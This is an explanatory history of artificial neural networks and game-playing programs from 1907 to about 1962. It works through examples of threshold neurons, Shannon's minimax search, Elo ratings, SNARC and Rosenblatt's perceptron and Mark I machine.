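# From electrical neurons to superhuman game players: artificial neural networks and games since 1943

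## How an artificial neuron works and how a program plays a game

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, called artificial neurons, that pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. The idea dates from mathematical descriptions of nerve cells in the 1940s, and games have been one of the main ways to test it. Over about eighty years, neural networks went from separating simple shapes to beating the best human players at Go, chess, two-player (heads-up) poker and other games. But the histories of neural networks and game-playing machines only partly overlap. Several famous victories came from programs without neural networks, including the 1997 win by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over world champion Garry Kasparov.

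In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave an early explanation of why a game makes a good test. He observed that chess has exact rules and an exact goal, and that it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People also generally believe that playing it well takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

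### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and gives an output that depends on the sum. In the simplest kind the output is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

output = 1 if s > θ, otherwise 0

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. An artificial neuron loosely resembles a nerve cell, which receives signals through junctions of differing strength and either fires or stays at rest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) traces the weighted sum to a 1943 model by the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, in which every signal was either on or off.

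Take a neuron with three inputs, weights of 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and a threshold of 0.3. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is

0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 + (−0.2) × 1 = 0.4

which is more than 0.3, so the output is 1. The second weight is the largest of the three but has no effect here, because its input is 0. The third is negative, so that input counts against firing.

Many later designs replace the abrupt step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. This helps with learning because a small change in a weight then produces a small change in the output. With a step, the same change usually has no effect and occasionally flips the output.

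### Layers, and what it means to learn a weight

Designers usually arrange artificial neurons in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the problem, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that feed back.

A chess position can enter such a network as a list of numbers. Shannon, who did not have neural networks in mind, coded each of the 64 squares as a whole number from −6 to +6, with zero for an empty square, positive numbers for the six kinds of White piece and negative numbers for Black's. A network that passes those 64 numbers to each of 100 hidden neurons, and their outputs to one final neuron, has 64 × 100 + 100 = 6,500 weights, which is tiny by modern standards. A value network's output estimates who is likely to win, while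 a policy network has an output for each possible move, showing how promising that move is.

Nobody knows how to choose 6,500 such weights by hand. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, people train a neural network to do a task rather than giving it a fixed set of instructions. Training means changing the weights to reduce the network's errors.

Here is one step of this for the neuron above. Suppose that for the inputs 1, 0 and 1 the correct output was 0, but the neuron gave 1. The sum was too high, so a simple rule lowers each weight whose input was 1 by 0.1. The first weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the third from −0.2 to −0.3. The second stays the same because its input was 0, so it didn't contribute to the mistake. The new sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the neuron now gives the right answer. The change may spoil its answers to other examples,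 so training goes through many examples many times in small steps. Networks with hidden layers are harder to train because the correct answers are known for the output but not for the hidden neurons, a problem that held the field up for years.

It is also unclear where the correct answers in a game should come from. One source is a collection of games by strong players, with the expert's move treated as the correct answer in each position. A program can also learn from the result of the game. Learning from rewards such as wins and losses, without correct answers, is called reinforcement learning, and when the program produces the games by playing against itself, the method is called self-play. The result gives little information about individual moves, since a loss after sixty moves does not show which move was bad.

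### The game tree and the evaluation function

The older way for a program to pick a move, and still a very powerful one, is to look ahead. From the current position, the program lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on. This produces a game tree, in which positions are the branching points, moves are the branches, and the positions where the program stops looking are the leaves.

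In principle, a program could solve chess by looking ahead. The game must end after a finite number of moves, so the program could work back from the endings and label every position as won for White, won for Black or drawn. In practice, there are far too many possible sequences of moves. Shannon took about 30 legal moves as typical, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side, and assumed about 40 such pairs of moves in a game. That makes 10¹²⁰ sequences. He calculated that a machine checking one sequence every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the true figure is around 10¹⁰⁶.

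So the program has to stop early and evaluate the positions it has reached, using a rule called the evaluation function that turns each position into a number. A few games have an exact evaluation function. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and the one who takes the last match wins. The player about to move will lose against correct play if, when the pile sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of ones. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose. A program with such a rule needs to look only one move ahead.

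Chess has no known rule of this kind, and Shannon offered a rough one. In a shortened notation it is

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

Each letter on the right-hand side stands for White's number minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; d, s and i are for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses; and m is for legal moves. If White has an extra rook while Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn, these differences add up to 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If White also has one more isolated pawn than Black and ten more legal moves, the total becomes 1 − 0.5 + 1 = +1.5, a modest advantage for White. Shannon described the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

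### Minimax on a small tree

Finally, the program combines the numbers at the leaves using minimax, a procedure that assumes both players will choose well. They move in turn, with White trying to reach a high number and Black a low one. Shannon illustrated minimax with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves. The leaf values in this table are invented, but the results for the three branches match his.

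| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Value if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | 0, +3, −6 | −6 |

The calculation runs backwards from the leaves. After move A, Black would pick the reply worth +1, the lowest of the three, so A is worth +1 to White. By the same reasoning B is worth −7 and C is worth −6. White takes the highest of these and plays A. The best leaf in the whole tree, +9, lies under move B, but White can reach it only if Black blunders. In symbols, White picks the move i that gives the largest value of

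min over j of f(position after White's move i and Black's reply j)

and a deeper search alternates more layers of maximum and minimum in the same way.

Looking ahead just three moves for each side leads to about 10⁹ positions, so at one microsecond per position Shannon's machine would have needed more than 16 minutes for every move. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the evaluation is worthless because one side is temporarily a queen ahead. Shannon therefore proposed following forcing lines until the position was quiet, and adding a second function to estimate which moves deserved examination. He had human players in mind. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 16 variations and just 44 positions when choosing a move.

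To keep its search tree small, a program thus has to judge how good a position is and which moves are worth considering. Value networks would later make the first judgement and policy networks the second. Most early chess programs were based on Shannon's paper, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, and they made these judgements using rules that people wrote.

### Dice and hidden cards

Minimax as just described relies on two properties of chess. The game involves no chance once the players have their colours, and it has perfect information, which means that both players can see everything that matters. Backgammon also has perfect information, since both players see the board and the roll, but its dice introduce chance. A program can still search its tree by averaging over the possible outcomes of each roll, weighted by their probabilities. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither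 player sees the other's pieces, has imperfect information. So does poker, where the cards also introduce chance.

Imperfect information causes more problems for the method than dice do. Suppose a poker player holds a king, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. There are 2 chips in the pot and the opponent bets 1 more. Calling wins 3 chips against the queen and loses 1 against the ace. The player cannot see which card the opponent holds and must act the same way in both cases, so the value of calling depends on how often the opponent bets with each card. If the opponent always bets, the two cards remain equally likely, and calling gains (3 − 1)/2 = 1 chip on average. If the opponent always bets the ace but bets the queen only one time in ten, a bet means an ace ten times out of eleven, and calling loses about 0.64 of a chip on average.

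The right decision differs between the two cases even though the cards and the bet are the same. The value of the position depends on how the opponent plays hands that the player never sees, so a program cannot assign one reliable value to the visible situation and work backwards as in chess. The program also has to be unpredictable, because an opponent could exploit a player who never bluffed or always did. Good poker therefore requires a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

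### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Players and programs need a common scale, and the usual one is the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player rated 2500 against one rated 2300, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score is 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or ten to one. Only the difference matters, so the formula treats a gap between two beginners just like an equal gap between two masters.

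After a game, a player's new rating is the old rating plus K × (actual score − expected score). Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, gives K as 10 for established top players. The 2500 player in this example would then gain 2.4 points for a win and lose 7.6 for a loss.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used results from over seven million rated games and found that a player rated 2500 with White against a player rated 2300 wins 69.3% of the time, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%. That gives a score of 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 predicted by the formula, which ignores who moves first. Berg estimated that playing White is worth about 35 rating points among strong human players.

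The formula fits programs less well. Among human players, the weaker side does somewhat better than the formula predicts when the rating gap is large. Berg found the opposite among chess programs rated above 2900. In his fitted model, a program rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performs as if it had another 119 points. Draws are also very common at that level, making up as much as 84% of games in some groups of equally rated programs.

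Ratings have meaning only within the group of players whose games produced them. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its scale as arbitrary in its regulations. The US federation has to convert FIDE ratings before it can use them, and under the formula in *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025), a FIDE rating of 2500 becomes 2570. Even more caution is needed with a program that has earned a rating of 3400 against other programs. It is very probably superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions, but the rating alone does not establish by how much. Measuring that margin requires games against people, or against programs that have played people.

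### Search, learning and neural networks

A program can use search, learning or a neural network without the other two. Shannon's basic design, for example, used search with a fixed evaluation function. Its chief weakness, as Shannon wrote, was that "the machine will not learn by mistakes", so it would play better only when a person improved the program.

A program can learn without search or a neural network. For example, a program for noughts and crosses can keep a table of every position and move it has tried, raise the entry after a win, lower it after a loss, and always play the move with the best record. A neural network does not have to learn either, because a designer can set every weight in a small one by hand. This is not feasible with thousands of weights, so in practice networks nearly always learn them. A trained network can choose a move directly from the position, without examining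 any of the opponent's possible replies.

Search, learning and neural networks are easiest to confuse in the evaluation function. Shannon's f(P) is a weighted sum, the same arithmetic an artificial neuron performs. He suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the weights based on the results of past games, though he thought the methods then available were impractical. Such a machine would both search and learn, but it would not contain a neural network, because a chess player has chosen what to count and the single sum goes directly to the search rather than through other neurons.

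## Neurons as equations and electrical circuits, 1907 to 1956

Physiologists described nerves with equations decades before anyone built an artificial neuron. In 1907 the French physiologist Louis Lapicque published a study of how strong and how long an electric pulse must be to excite a frog's nerve. *Lapicque's 1907 paper* (Brunel and van Rossum, 2007) describes his apparatus. Single nerve cells were hard to isolate, so Lapicque stimulated the whole sciatic nerve, which drives the leg muscle. To make pulses of a few milliseconds, he fired a bullet at two wires. The bullet closed the circuit at the first wire and broke it at the second, so the distance between the wires set the length of the pulse. For each length, he varied the voltage to find the lowest that excited the nerve, presumably by watching whether the leg moved.

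Lapicque treated the nerve's membrane as a capacitor with a leak. The capacitor stores electric charge, and the leak is a resistance through which the charge drains away. In modern notation, a steady current I that starts at time 0 produces the voltage

V(t) = IR(1 − e^(−t/RC))

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. The voltage climbs quickly at first and then levels off at IR, when charge leaks out as fast as it comes in. If the nerve responds once the voltage reaches a threshold V*, a pulse of length t needs a current of at least

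I = I₀ / (1 − e^(−t/RC)), where I₀ = V*/R

I₀ is the weakest current that works when the pulse can last indefinitely, and shorter pulses need more current. If RC is 2 milliseconds, for example, a 2-millisecond pulse needs about 1.6 times I₀, and a half-millisecond pulse needs about 4.5 times I₀.

The circuit models how a nerve adds up its inputs while the effect of each one fades. Two weak pulses in quick succession can reach a threshold that they would miss if they were further apart. The product RC, called the time constant, sets how fast the effect fades. Doubling the area of the membrane doubles C and halves R, so the time constant does not depend on how much of the nerve the electrodes touch. Brunel and van Rossum consider this link between excitability and the properties of the membrane to be Lapicque's real contribution, because his equation did not fit his own measurements very well.

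According to Brunel and van Rossum, theorists first defined and analysed the integrate-and-fire model in the 1960s. In this model, a cell's voltage builds up to a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. Lapicque often gets credit for more than his 1907 circuit, and the P.I. Nixon Medical Historical Library's *The Louis Lapicque Papers* (2014) attributes this model to him, but he had no hypothesis about how a nerve generates its impulse or how the membrane recovers afterwards. His circuit also describes only a single stretch of membrane, so it doesn't explain what many connected cells could do together.

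### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

Warren McCulloch came to that question from psychiatry. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) traces his interest in it to an idea he had in the 1920s about the smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and it implied something about its cause. Around 1929 he realised that nerve impulses might be psychons. He lacked the mathematics to develop the idea until he met Walter Pitts in Chicago around the end of 1941. Pitts had left home at about 15 and never took a degree, but he had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and was already publishing on networks of neurons.

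McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, based their theory on five assumptions:

- A neuron either fires or does not.
- It fires only if a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where other neurons connect to it) are excited at nearly the same time.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse, so time advances in equal steps.
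- A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that step.
- The structure of the network never changes.

The 1943 neuron differs in two ways from the weighted sum of the previous section. It has no adjustable weights, although one neuron can form several synapses on another and so count more than once. Also, a single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing, whereas a negative weight would only subtract from the total. McCulloch and Pitts proved that the kind of inhibition makes little difference to what networks can do, since a network built on either kind can reproduce the behaviour of the other, perhaps with a longer delay. Physiological evidence later favoured subtraction, and McCulloch acknowledged in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* that inhibitions "had been found to sum", as excitations do.

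Such neurons can carry out logical operations. In the table, neuron C needs two excited synapses to fire, and it responds at each step to what A and B did one step earlier.

| C fires if | Connections from A to C | Connections from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| A or B fired (OR) | 2 excitatory | 2 excitatory |
| A and B both fired (AND) | 1 excitatory | 1 excitatory |
| A fired and B did not (AND NOT) | 2 excitatory | 1 inhibitory |

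A neuron that receives no input cannot fire, so a plain NOT also needs a neuron, A, that fires at every step. A does this if it has two excitatory synapses onto itself and something has made it fire once. With the connections in the last row of the table, C then fires exactly when B did not fire at the previous step.

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to combine these pieces to order, using a trick of the senses as their example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays there feels cold. In their network, the neuron for warmth fires at time t if

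the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or the cold receptor fired at t − 3 but not at t − 2

and the neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. A single pulse from the cold receptor at time 0 thus produces warmth at time 3. Pulses at times 0 and 1 produce cold at time 2. (By the same formula they also produce warmth at time 4, after the object has gone, which was not part of the illusion.) McCulloch and Pitts did not claim that the nervous system is wired this way, and pointed out that other networks would produce the same illusion.

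Someone had to work out every connection in advance, and the network did not learn, though McCulloch and Pitts knew that animals do. They described a synapse that has no effect until its input and the receiving neuron have been active together, and then showed that a fixed network could imitate it. Suppose neuron B always makes C fire, and A should do so only after A and B have fired together at least once. Their firing together starts a loop of activity that never stops, and from then on the loop lets A's signals through to C. The network can therefore form only one association, which the designer has to choose and build in beforehand. McCulloch and Pitts stressed that the equivalence was a logical one, and that they took real learning to be a lasting physical change.

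Piccinini (2004) argues in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that neural network research began before the 1943 paper, which historians often name as its starting point. A group around the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky at the University of Chicago, which included Pitts, was already doing mathematical work on networks of nerve fibres. The group used the continuous mathematics of physics to describe how often fibres fired. Piccinini argues that the 1943 paper was the first to use logic and Alan Turing's theory of computation to explain how nerve cells could carry out mental functions. Dividing time into equal steps made this possible, because each pulse could then stand for a statement that is true or false.

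Piccinini also corrects a common claim, which McCulloch himself helped to spread, that the paper proved neural networks could compute anything a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.) McCulloch and Pitts asserted a result of this kind without proving it, and only for networks equipped with a tape. They expected networks without a tape to compute less, and the logician Stephen Kleene later proved that such networks are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The theory had its most practical effect in engineering, where John von Neumann used the networks to describe the circuits of digital computers. McCulloch's friend Jerome Lettvin remembered that neurobiologists ignored them.

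### Hebb's rule

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb put lasting change at the centre of his theory in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in making another fire, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. Hebb stated this in words. The simplest modern version for the weight w from neuron A to neuron B is

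change in w = η × a × b

where a and b are the activities of the two neurons and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. If both are active (a = b = 1) the connection gets stronger by η, and if either is silent nothing changes. The rule needs no teacher and no correct answers, and each connection changes according to the two cells it joins.

Hebb thought that repetition would bind cells into groups, which he called cell assemblies. An assembly would be the physical form of an idea, and a chain of assemblies would be a train of thought. In *A Review of Cell Assemblies*, Huyck and Passmore define an assembly as a fairly small set of connected neurons, formed by learning, that can keep itself active after the outside stimulus has gone.

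As it stands, the rule can only increase weights. It also doesn't distinguish useful behaviour from useless behaviour, so a rat's wrong turn strengthens connections just as a right turn does. The first learning machine built from artificial neurons addressed this second problem by adding a reward.

### SNARC, a machine that learned from rewards

Marvin Minsky, a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton, had read McCulloch and Pitts as an undergraduate and wanted to build a network that learned. He and Dean Edmonds, a physics student who was good at electronics, built one at Harvard in the summer of 1951. They called it SNARC, short for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It had 40 neurons and about 300 vacuum tubes and was the size of a grand piano.

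One of the 40 units survives, and Minsky explained its parts on camera in 2011, in Web of Stories' *Show and tell*. When a signal arrived, the unit passed it on with a probability set by a knob like a radio's volume control, from never when the knob was fully down to always when it was fully up. The 40 knobs were the machine's long-term memory. Minsky called each unit a neuron, though it behaved more like a single adjustable connection, with a probability in place of a weight.

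A signal that got through charged a capacitor, which then drained through a resistor over a few seconds. The same leaky circuit that Lapicque had used to model the membrane served here as a short-term record of which units had just been active.

When the machine did something its operators liked, they pressed a button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected each knob to the chain only if that unit's capacitor still held some charge, and the more charge was left, the further the knob turned. If the charge decays with a time constant of 2 seconds, a unit that passed a signal 1 second before the button press still has e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its charge, and one that did so 5 seconds before has 8%. If the knobs turn in proportion to the charge, the more recent unit's knob moves more than seven times as far as the other's. The knob of a unit that passed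 no signal does not move.

SNARC was an early mechanical answer to a problem that also arises in games, where the result does not show which moves deserve the credit. It credited recent actions, giving the most credit to the last one. This works when good actions come just before the reward, but it also rewards any useless action taken in the same few seconds, and only repetition can average out such accidents.

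Minsky and Edmonds tried the machine on a maze. A "rat" was a signal that started somewhere in the network and moved from unit to unit towards a chosen end point, while an array of lights showed where it was. It wandered at random at first, then rewards made successful turns more likely. In a 1981 profile in the *New Yorker*, Minsky recalled that an accident in the wiring allowed two or three rats to run at once, and that the others tended to follow one that had found a good path. Something among the many tubes and thousands of soldered joints was usually broken, but because he and Edmonds had made many of the connections at random, the loss of one neuron made little difference.

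SNARC "learnt some things and it couldn't learn some other things", Minsky said in 2011, and after a few experiments he decided that the theory behind it was not good enough. The machine acted more or less at random until a reward came, and it could not form plans. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, Minsky recalled that for his doctoral thesis he turned to machines that would look ahead and compare predictions of what would happen next. He later became one of the best-known critics of simple neural networks.

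Almost all of this comes from Minsky's own recollections, given thirty and sixty years later, which do not always agree. In 1981 he said the Office of Naval Research had funded the machine. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, from 2011, he named the Air Force, and hesitated between 1951 and 1952 for the date before settling on 1951. He also said in 2011 that the maze was a copy of one Claude Shannon had built for a relay-based maze-running machine. The magazine *The Scientist* reported in 2019 that the rats took fewer wrong turns as they learned, but that it is unclear how Minsky and Edmonds tracked the output. Nobody can repeat the test, because Minsky lent the machine to students at Dartmouth College and no one could find it when he asked for it about ten years later. The surviving unit makes the mechanism easy to believe, but how well the whole machine learned is much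 less certain, since no record of scores survives.

### The first networks inside digital computers

Minsky had considered simulating his network on a computer, but he thought the computers of 1951 were too small for any interesting learning. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, simulated a neural network on a computer. They connected the simulated neurons at random and had the program adjust the connections until the network performed a simple task. They summarized and extended this work in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference* (1955).

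The 1955 networks had 16 neurons, 8 for input and 8 for output, each connected to any other with probability 0.75. Each neuron had a threshold, a recovery period after firing, and an excitation that decayed with time. The activity of the output neurons gave a single number, which could be positive, negative or zero. The program fed the input neurons the pattern 11110000 while the number was positive and 00001111 while it was negative. The network had to bring the number back to zero. In training, the program pushed the number alternately to either side of zero, waiting each time for it to return, while adjusting the connections. The number returned slowly at first, and eventually almost immediately. Training took about five minutes.

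Occasionally a network failed to learn. Clark and Farley blamed unlucky random connections, and expected failures to become rarer in larger networks. They also tested whether the method worked on noisy input by flipping each input digit with a probability between 0.06 and 0.25. Most networks still learned, but one or two out of about half a dozen did not in the time available.

In a second experiment, Clark and Farley tested networks on patterns that had not been used in training. They trained each network on the two original patterns, switched off further learning, and presented all 256 possible inputs, which took 45 minutes per network. They expected a network to classify a pattern by whether most of its ones were in the first half or the second. Of the 256 patterns, 186 have more ones in one half than in the other. The following table totals the counts they printed for these patterns.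 Its last row is accurate to within one or two patterns.

| Network | Expected side | Wrong side | Neutral or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical network before training | 47 | 58 | 81 |
| First trained network | 96 | 16 | 74 |
| Second trained network | 78 | 19 | 89 |
| Third trained network (run with extra noise) | 96 | 27 | 63 |
| Majority vote of the three trained networks | 92 | 8 | 86 |

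Training on two examples had roughly doubled the number of patterns on the expected side and cut the errors by more than half. The networks had therefore generalised, but crudely, as they still gave no clear answer to a large share of the patterns. Clark and Farley used the majority vote to reduce the remaining errors, which worked because different networks tended to be wrong about different patterns. By these counts, the vote removed errors but did not add correct answers.

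Clark and Farley compared the result with the behaviour of rats. Rats trained to tell a solid vertical rectangle from a horizontal one can also tell vertical rows of dots from horizontal rows. A network that counts overlapping points could do the same if something else first centred the picture. Clark and Farley added that the rat's brain need not work this way.

At IBM, Nathaniel Rochester and three colleagues simulated networks on an IBM 704 computer to find out whether Hebb's assemblies would form. They reported the results in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (Rochester, Holland and colleagues, 1956). The other gap in Hebb's rule gave reason to doubt that assemblies would form. If neurons only excite one another and connections only get stronger, activity that starts to spread goes on spreading. Milner (1957), a psychologist who revised Hebb's theory, pointed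 out that such a network has just two stable states, "full on" and "full off". Either every neuron fires as fast as it can or none fires at all, so no separate group of cells can stand for one idea. Milner added inhibition to the theory, so that an active group could suppress the neurons around it.

Rochester and colleagues tested the ideas of both men. Cell assemblies formed in an initially unorganised network, then grew and broke up. The simulation also produced a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did not yet behave exactly as the theory required, and the team proposed changing both the theory and the simulation before trying again.

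## The perceptron and what it could recognise, 1957 to 1962

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt first described the perceptron in 1957, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. Like Clark and Farley, he connected many of his artificial neurons at random, and like Hebb he wanted to explain how a brain stores what it learns. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) adopted the view that the brain stores memories as changes in its connections, rather than as coded images that it compares with each new sight. A familiar sight would then set off the right response without any comparison. Each memory would use a large share of the network, so damage to one part should weaken every memory slightly and erase none.

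### Three layers, one of which learns

A simple perceptron has three layers. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit receives connections from several sensory units picked at random, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fires if the excitatory signals exceed the inhibitory ones by at least a threshold. The association units send their signals to a response unit. Only the connections into the response unit have adjustable weights, which Rosenblatt called "values". The response unit adds up the weights (v₁, v₂ and so on) of the association units that fired. Its output is +1 if this sum, u, is positive and −1 if it is negative, which could stand for "square" and "circle". A perceptron with several response units can classify the same picture in several ways.

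An association unit with two excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2 fires only if both excitatory inputs are lit and the inhibitory one is dark. If a pattern lights 30% of the sensory units, each such association unit has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 chance of firing, so about 32 out of 512 would fire. Which ones fire depends on the pattern. Two patterns that cover much of the same area activate many of the same units, so what the perceptron learns about one carries over to the other.

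Rosenblatt worked out when training on some patterns helps a perceptron classify new ones. To tell circles from squares, for example, an association unit that responds to one circle should be more likely than average to respond to another circle, and less likely than average to respond to a square. If so, accuracy on new circles eventually approaches accuracy on the circles used in training, and both improve as the number of association units grows. If the patterns are random dots assigned arbitrarily to two classes, there is nothing to generalise, and accuracy on new patterns stays at 50%. Rosenblatt also pointed out that, for a simple perceptron, similarity depends on how much the areas of two patterns overlap, not on their outlines.

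### Learning from errors

In the simplest training method, which Rosenblatt called forced learning, the experimenter set the correct response by hand and the machine strengthened the links between the active association units and that response. It did this at every showing, even if the perceptron would have answered correctly. The error-correction rule, like the training step for a single neuron described earlier, changed the weights only after a mistake. It added 1 to the weight of every association unit that fired if the answer should have been positive, and subtracted 1 if it should have been negative.

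An example adapted from Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, shows the difference between the two methods. A long bar activates two association units, and a short bar activates only the first. The perceptron should answer +1 to the long bar and −1 to the short one. Both weights start at zero, the bars appear in turn, and a sum of zero counts as a mistake.

| Showing | Pattern | Sum u | Correct sign | New v₁ | New v₂ |
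|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short bar | 0 | − | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Long bar | −1 | + | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Short bar | 0 | − | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Long bar | 0 | + | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Short bar | 0 | − | −1 | 2 |

The long bar now gives −1 + 2 = +1 and the short bar gives −1, so both answers are right and the weights stop changing. The first weight had to become negative, even though its unit responds to both bars.

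Forced learning would have made the same five changes, because the perceptron got all five showings wrong. But at the sixth showing it would have strengthened the response to the long bar again, raising v₁ to 0, and the perceptron would no longer have classified the short bar correctly. After that, v₂ would have grown without limit while v₁ went back and forth between −1 and 0. Rosenblatt warned of the same trouble when one class appears much more often than another, as the letter E does compared with X in English text.

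### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's main theoretical result was that the error-correction rule finds weights that classify every pattern in a finite set correctly, if such weights exist. As long as training keeps returning to every pattern, the rule finds them after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the patterns.

The proof sets upper and lower bounds on L, the sum of the squares of the weights. All weights start at zero. A correction happens only when u is zero or has the wrong sign, so each one raises L by at most M, the largest number of association units that any pattern activates. After N corrections, L is at most MN. If a solution exists, each correction also moves the weights partly towards it, so the corrections cannot keep cancelling each other out. L is then at least cN²/n, where n is the number of patterns and c is a positive number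 that depends on which association units the patterns share. Because N² grows faster than N, the corrections must stop, and there can be at most nM/c of them.

For the two bars, n = 2, M = 2 and c is about 0.38, so the limit is 10 corrections. The example needed 5. Rosenblatt acknowledged that such limits are usually poor estimates of the actual number of steps, and that his first published proof was not rigorous. He credited the mathematicians H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph and Harry Kesten with much of the final version.

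If no set of weights classifies every pattern correctly, some pattern will always produce a mistake and the weights will never settle. Rosenblatt showed that once there are more patterns than association units, at least one way of dividing the patterns into two classes has no solution. As the number of patterns grows further, the chance that a randomly chosen division has a solution falls towards zero.

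A simulation from the same research programme illustrates how restrictive this can be. In a paper that Rosenblatt (1963) included in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, C. Kesler and G. Nagy trained a single threshold unit with five inputs. They drew 64 sets of ten patterns and tried all 1,024 ways of dividing each set into two classes, for a total of 65,536 problems. The unit learned 3,186 of them, or about 5%. This figure understates the unit's ability, because at least half of the sets contained the same pattern more than once, and many divisions of those sets required two different answers to one pattern, which no machine could learn.

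More association units make more classifications possible. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron can represent any classification if it has one association unit for every possible pattern. With 400 sensory units that are either on or off, this would take 2⁴⁰⁰ association units, or about 10¹²⁰, which is also Shannon's figure for the number of possible chess games. Rosenblatt called the construction "clearly uneconomical". It would also fail to generalise, since no two patterns would share a unit.

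The theorem covers only the patterns used in training, and does not guarantee that the perceptron will learn them quickly or classify new ones correctly. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with a finite number of possible weight settings will eventually find a solution even if each mistake changes the active weights at random, though he expected this cruder method to be far slower.

### The Mark I

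The laboratory also built a physical perceptron, the Mark I. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 photoresistors in a 20-by-20 grid where the film would normally be. Each photoresistor switched a relay on or off. Behind these, the machine had 512 association units and 8 response units.

Each association unit could have up to 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory connections from the photoresistors. An IBM 704 computer chose these at random and printed them, one association unit to a page, and an operator then plugged in the wires by hand. Rewiring was slow and wore out the sockets quickly, so Hay and colleagues advised against doing it often. If earlier errors had filled the socket that the printout called for, they told the operator to use the one next to it, reasoning that such errors would be random too.

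The machine stored its weights as the positions of 512 potentiometers, variable resistors like the volume knobs in Minsky's SNARC. A small electric motor turned each potentiometer, whose position set a voltage between −11 and +11 volts. A response unit added up the voltages from the association units that had fired and switched on if the total exceeded its threshold. To change a weight, the machine ran the motor, which took about 16 minutes to turn the shaft once at the full 50 volts.

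If one turn covered the whole 22-volt range, a weight changed by about 0.023 volts per second. A response unit's threshold could be as low as 0.005 volts, so a correction could begin to affect the answer in less than a second, but moving a weight from one end of its range to the other took many minutes.

On paper, a correction adds 1 to a weight, but on the Mark I it lasted as long as the operator kept a switch closed. The operator showed the machine a pattern, pressed a button to make it respond, and looked at the lights to see which response units were wrong. Closing the switch for a wrong unit started the motors of its active association units. The operator made the machine respond again every few seconds and opened the switch once the answer was right. Checking less often risked making the correction too large.

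Erasing what the machine had learned was slow as well. The motors stopped below a certain voltage, so weights fading towards zero stopped just short of it and kept their signs, which preserved the old memory. To erase it, the operator first had the machine drive every weight to a negative value, then let them all fade, and finally centred what remained on zero. The first two stages took about 10 minutes each, and operators knew a stage had finished when they could no longer hear the motors.

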